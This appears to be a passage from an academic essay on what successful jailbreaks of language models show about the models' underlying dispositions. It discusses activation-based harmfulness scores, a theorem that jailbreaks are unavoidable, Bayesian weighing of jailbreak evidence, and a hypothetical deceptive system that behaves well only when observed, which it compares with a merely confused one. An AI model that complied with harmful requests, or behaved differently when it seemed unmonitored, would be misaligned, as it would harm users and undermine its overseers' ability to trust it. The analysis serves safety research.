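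Ball and colleagues tested this with a harmfulness score. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a harmfulness direction. The score for each jailbreak was how closely the activations at the end of the request matched this direction. Successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the score in most of the four models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

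The two types of jailbreak that lowered the score most were far from the most successful, though they should have succeeded most often if this drop caused the success. Another type lowered the score relatively little in Qwen but succeeded with 97% of the requests. Ball and her co-workers conclude that jailbreaks probably don't work only by weakening the harm signal, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

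The score may also partly measure the decision to refuse, because the model refused harmless questions when Ball and her co-workers added the harmfulness direction to them. When they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the words of the request, which should depend less on that decision, the score dropped less in every model except MPT 7B. An earlier study of Vicuna, which they cite, found that the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones under two effective jailbreaks. This fits Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that a jailbreak can work without hiding the harm.

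A better comparison would use failed attempts, because adding a long, odd text to a question may lower the score whether or not the jailbreak works. If successful and failed attempts of the same type had equally low scores, the drop couldn't explain why only some of them worked. Harmless questions with the same text added would also be a useful comparison, because they would show how far the added text alone moves the activations.

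Failure to detect harm is a more convincing explanation for a successful jailbreak when the prompt never states the harmful aim. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with such prompts, GPT-OSS-20B often failed to detect the harm when it reasoned only briefly. But in moderately resourced languages, models can represent harm and still not refuse.

### Concealment or a badly learned rule?

Even a detailed record of behaviour may not settle which of these explanations is correct. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, illustrates this with two gardening robots whose owners want a natural garden of native plants. One has misunderstood what a beautiful garden is and plants tulips in hexagons. The other understands but prefers grass, which is less work, and plants native flowers only when its owner is due to visit. An owner who visits occasionally might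 see only that the garden isn't right.

Young distinguishes the two cases by where information is lost. Let H be the goal the human intended, A the system's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O whether anyone is observing. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In the confused system, the goal tells us little about what the human wanted, so I(H; A) is low, but behaviour follows the goal whether or not anyone is watching. In the deceptive system, behaviour reveals the goal much less under observation:

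I(A; B | O = observed) is much smaller than I(A; B | O = unobserved)

A successful jailbreak has two possible explanations. The model may have learned a patchy version of the safety rule, which another goal easily overrides. Or the model may follow the rule only when it seems to be supervised, and the jailbreak makes it seem unsupervised. Only the second explanation involves a hidden goal that training failed to change.

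Young proposes varying whether the model has reason to think someone is observing it. If a model complied with 20% of harmful requests whether or not the context suggested monitoring, a badly learned rule would explain this well. If it complied with 2% under apparent monitoring and 40% without it, concealment would become more plausible. But a message that nobody is watching can also read as permission, so a model that simply obeys might show the same difference.

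Measuring the information itself would be harder, because it would take many models with different goals that were known in advance. A single trained model has only one set of goals, and something that doesn't vary carries no information in this sense. Young suggests starting with a simple artificial agent and accepts that nobody can yet read the goals of a large language model directly.

### Why some prompt nearly always works

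Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue mathematically that jailbreaks are unavoidable. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, the wording around it. Each concept has n possible replies, some harmful and some safe, and the model assigns each reply a probability. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of the harmful replies reaches a small threshold p. The user can change only the query, and can shift the probabilities by at most a distance ε.

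Their theorem puts a lower limit on the chance that such a user finds a jailbreak:

chance ≥ 1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, as before. The quantity a grows with the number of harmful replies, h, and is approximately

a = (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

The last quantity, γ, measures how densely possible trained models cluster in the safest region, relative to an even spread over all possible probabilities.

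The theorem's lower bound on the user's success rate depends heavily on γ, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 101 possible replies, 5 of them harmful, with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Then a is −2, the user's influence adds 2, and Φ(0) is 0.5. If γ is 1, the user succeeds at least half the time. If γ is 2, the bound falls to zero and is uninformative. With ε = 0.4, the bound is about 95% for γ = 2, but it falls to zero once γ reaches 44. Good safety training should make γ large, so the theorem rules out perfect safety only for models that training hasn't concentrated very strongly in the safest region.

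The theorem also rests on the assumption that safety training leaves the harmful replies possible. Su, Kempe and Ullrich defend this by looking at how developers usually train models on human preferences. The model earns a reward r for good replies and pays a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its earlier version. The best solution to this problem is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

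Suppose a harmful reply and a refusal were equally likely before training, and the reward for the refusal is 10β higher. The harmful reply then ends up with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A larger difference in reward would shrink that probability further, but no finite difference would bring it to zero.

The formula applies equally to every other reply that had some probability beforehand, including many that nobody would regard as a tendency of the model. A prompt can produce a behaviour that has no old habit behind it, as with Bigelow and colleagues' switched labels. So the mere existence of a prompt that produces a behaviour shows very little about what the model was disposed to do before reading that prompt.

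Even if jailbreaks are unavoidable, some models are harder to jailbreak than others. Su, Kempe and Ullrich changed the training so that the penalty compares the model's reply to a harmful request with its earlier reply to a safer version of that request. Across eleven kinds of test, some of them plain requests, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. On the proportion account of dispositions, this drop matters even though some prompt still works on both models, just as we wouldn't call a concrete block fragile because a hammer could break it by hitting its one weak spot.

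### How much should a success change our minds?

Bayes' rule makes the point about evidence exact. Let D be the hypothesis that the old disposition is intact, and E what we observe. Then

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | not D) × (1 − P(D))]

An observation supports D, the hypothesis that the old disposition is intact, to the extent that it is more likely if D is true than if D is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D starts with a probability of 0.30. A strong jailbreak works 95% of the time on a model with the old disposition and 90% of the time on a model without it, because obedience or role play is enough to produce the behaviour. A content-neutral condition, such as a distracting task, would bring out the behaviour in 50% of models with the disposition and 5% of models without it.

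| Observation | Probability if D is true | Probability if D is false | New probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak works | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| The jailbreak fails | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The neutral condition brings out the behaviour | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| The neutral condition has no effect | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

In a model that has the disposition, the jailbreak is nearly twice as likely as the neutral condition to produce the behaviour. However, its success hardly changes the probability that a model has the disposition; its failure would change it more. The jailbreak is the better tool for finding out whether a model can cause harm, but the neutral condition is better for finding out why it does.

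A successful jailbreak is even weaker evidence when it was found by trying many prompts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working on a model without the disposition, a thousand independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. A report that gives only the successful prompt omits the number of attempts, which we need to interpret the result.

Several successes are stronger evidence if they are independent. Twenty jailbreaks like the one in the table would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.56, but only if each added its own evidence, and the shared component that Ball and colleagues found suggests that they wouldn't. Two content-neutral conditions that worked in unrelated ways would raise the probability to 0.98. Noise in the weights and a demanding second task might be such a pair, provided that both left the model's other abilities intact.

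The best way to estimate how often a method works without the disposition is to try it on a model that never learned the behaviour. Su, Zhou and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. For the malicious character in Llama, their prompts worked 76% of the time on the trained copy and 1% of the time on the original. With these rates in Bayes' rule, a single success would raise the probability that the disposition is intact from 0.30 to 0.97. So a prompt that supplies a character can be informative if it reliably fails on models that lack the character.

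We don't have this comparison for an ordinary chat model. The original models in that study had also been through pretraining and safety training, so they can't show what a model without the old tendency would do. Researchers could in principle create such a model by filtering examples of the tendency out of the pretraining data while keeping the knowledge.

What a model adds without being asked can also be evidence of its disposition. The copies trained on malicious replies gave malicious answers even to harmless or barely related questions, and obedience doesn't explain this, since nobody had asked for harm. Technical detail in a harmful answer is weaker evidence, because a user who asks for instructions is asking for detail, and the model may need only knowledge and ability to supply it. It would be more telling if the model made particular choices that the prompt didn't suggest and that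 the pretrained version also makes, such as the same targets or motives.

### What a lapse shows about a person

People argue about each other's lapses in much the same way. If a normally courteous man insults a colleague after several drinks, one friend might say the drink revealed what he really thinks, while another might say he really is courteous and the drink stopped him from being himself.

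The first friend has a reasonable argument. Alcohol can't supply the words of an insult, so they must have come from somewhere in the man. The research on drinking and prejudice that Fazio and Olson reviewed also suggests that people already had the associations they act on after a few drinks. But this doesn't show that the man values what he said.

If Petty and colleagues' former smoker has a cigarette on a bad day, he acts on an old evaluation that he rejects. The lapse is some evidence of what he values, but his years of refusing cigarettes are more. We usually take a person's efforts as a sign of what matters to them, so anyone who thinks the lapse shows the real man has to explain why his effort should count against him.

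The dispute over internal masks also applies here. Following Ashwell, we could say that a man is irascible but hides his temper, even though the restraint is his own. Handfield and Bird's argument suggests instead that such lasting restraint is part of how he is disposed to behave. Both sides can agree about when he shouted and when he kept quiet, so another lapse wouldn't settle the dispute.

We also judge lapses by what led to them. Most of us think worse of someone who volunteers for a fraud than of someone who gives in after a week of skilful persuasion. Young points out that the law separates negligence from intent, which a court can't do from the damage alone. A jailbreak is usually more like the week of persuasion than like getting someone drunk. Often it is like handing someone a script and asking them to read it aloud.

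One test of what a person values is what they stand by after calm reflection. This test would favour a chat model's refusals, since models tend to refuse more when they have time to reason about a safety policy. But the same post-training produced both the refusals and the reflection, so a critic who thinks the training only hides the old disposition will say the same of the reflection. A person's second thoughts come from their own history, including arguments they lost and things they came to regret. A developer chose most of the corresponding history for a model, and the training was meant in part to make the model agree with it.
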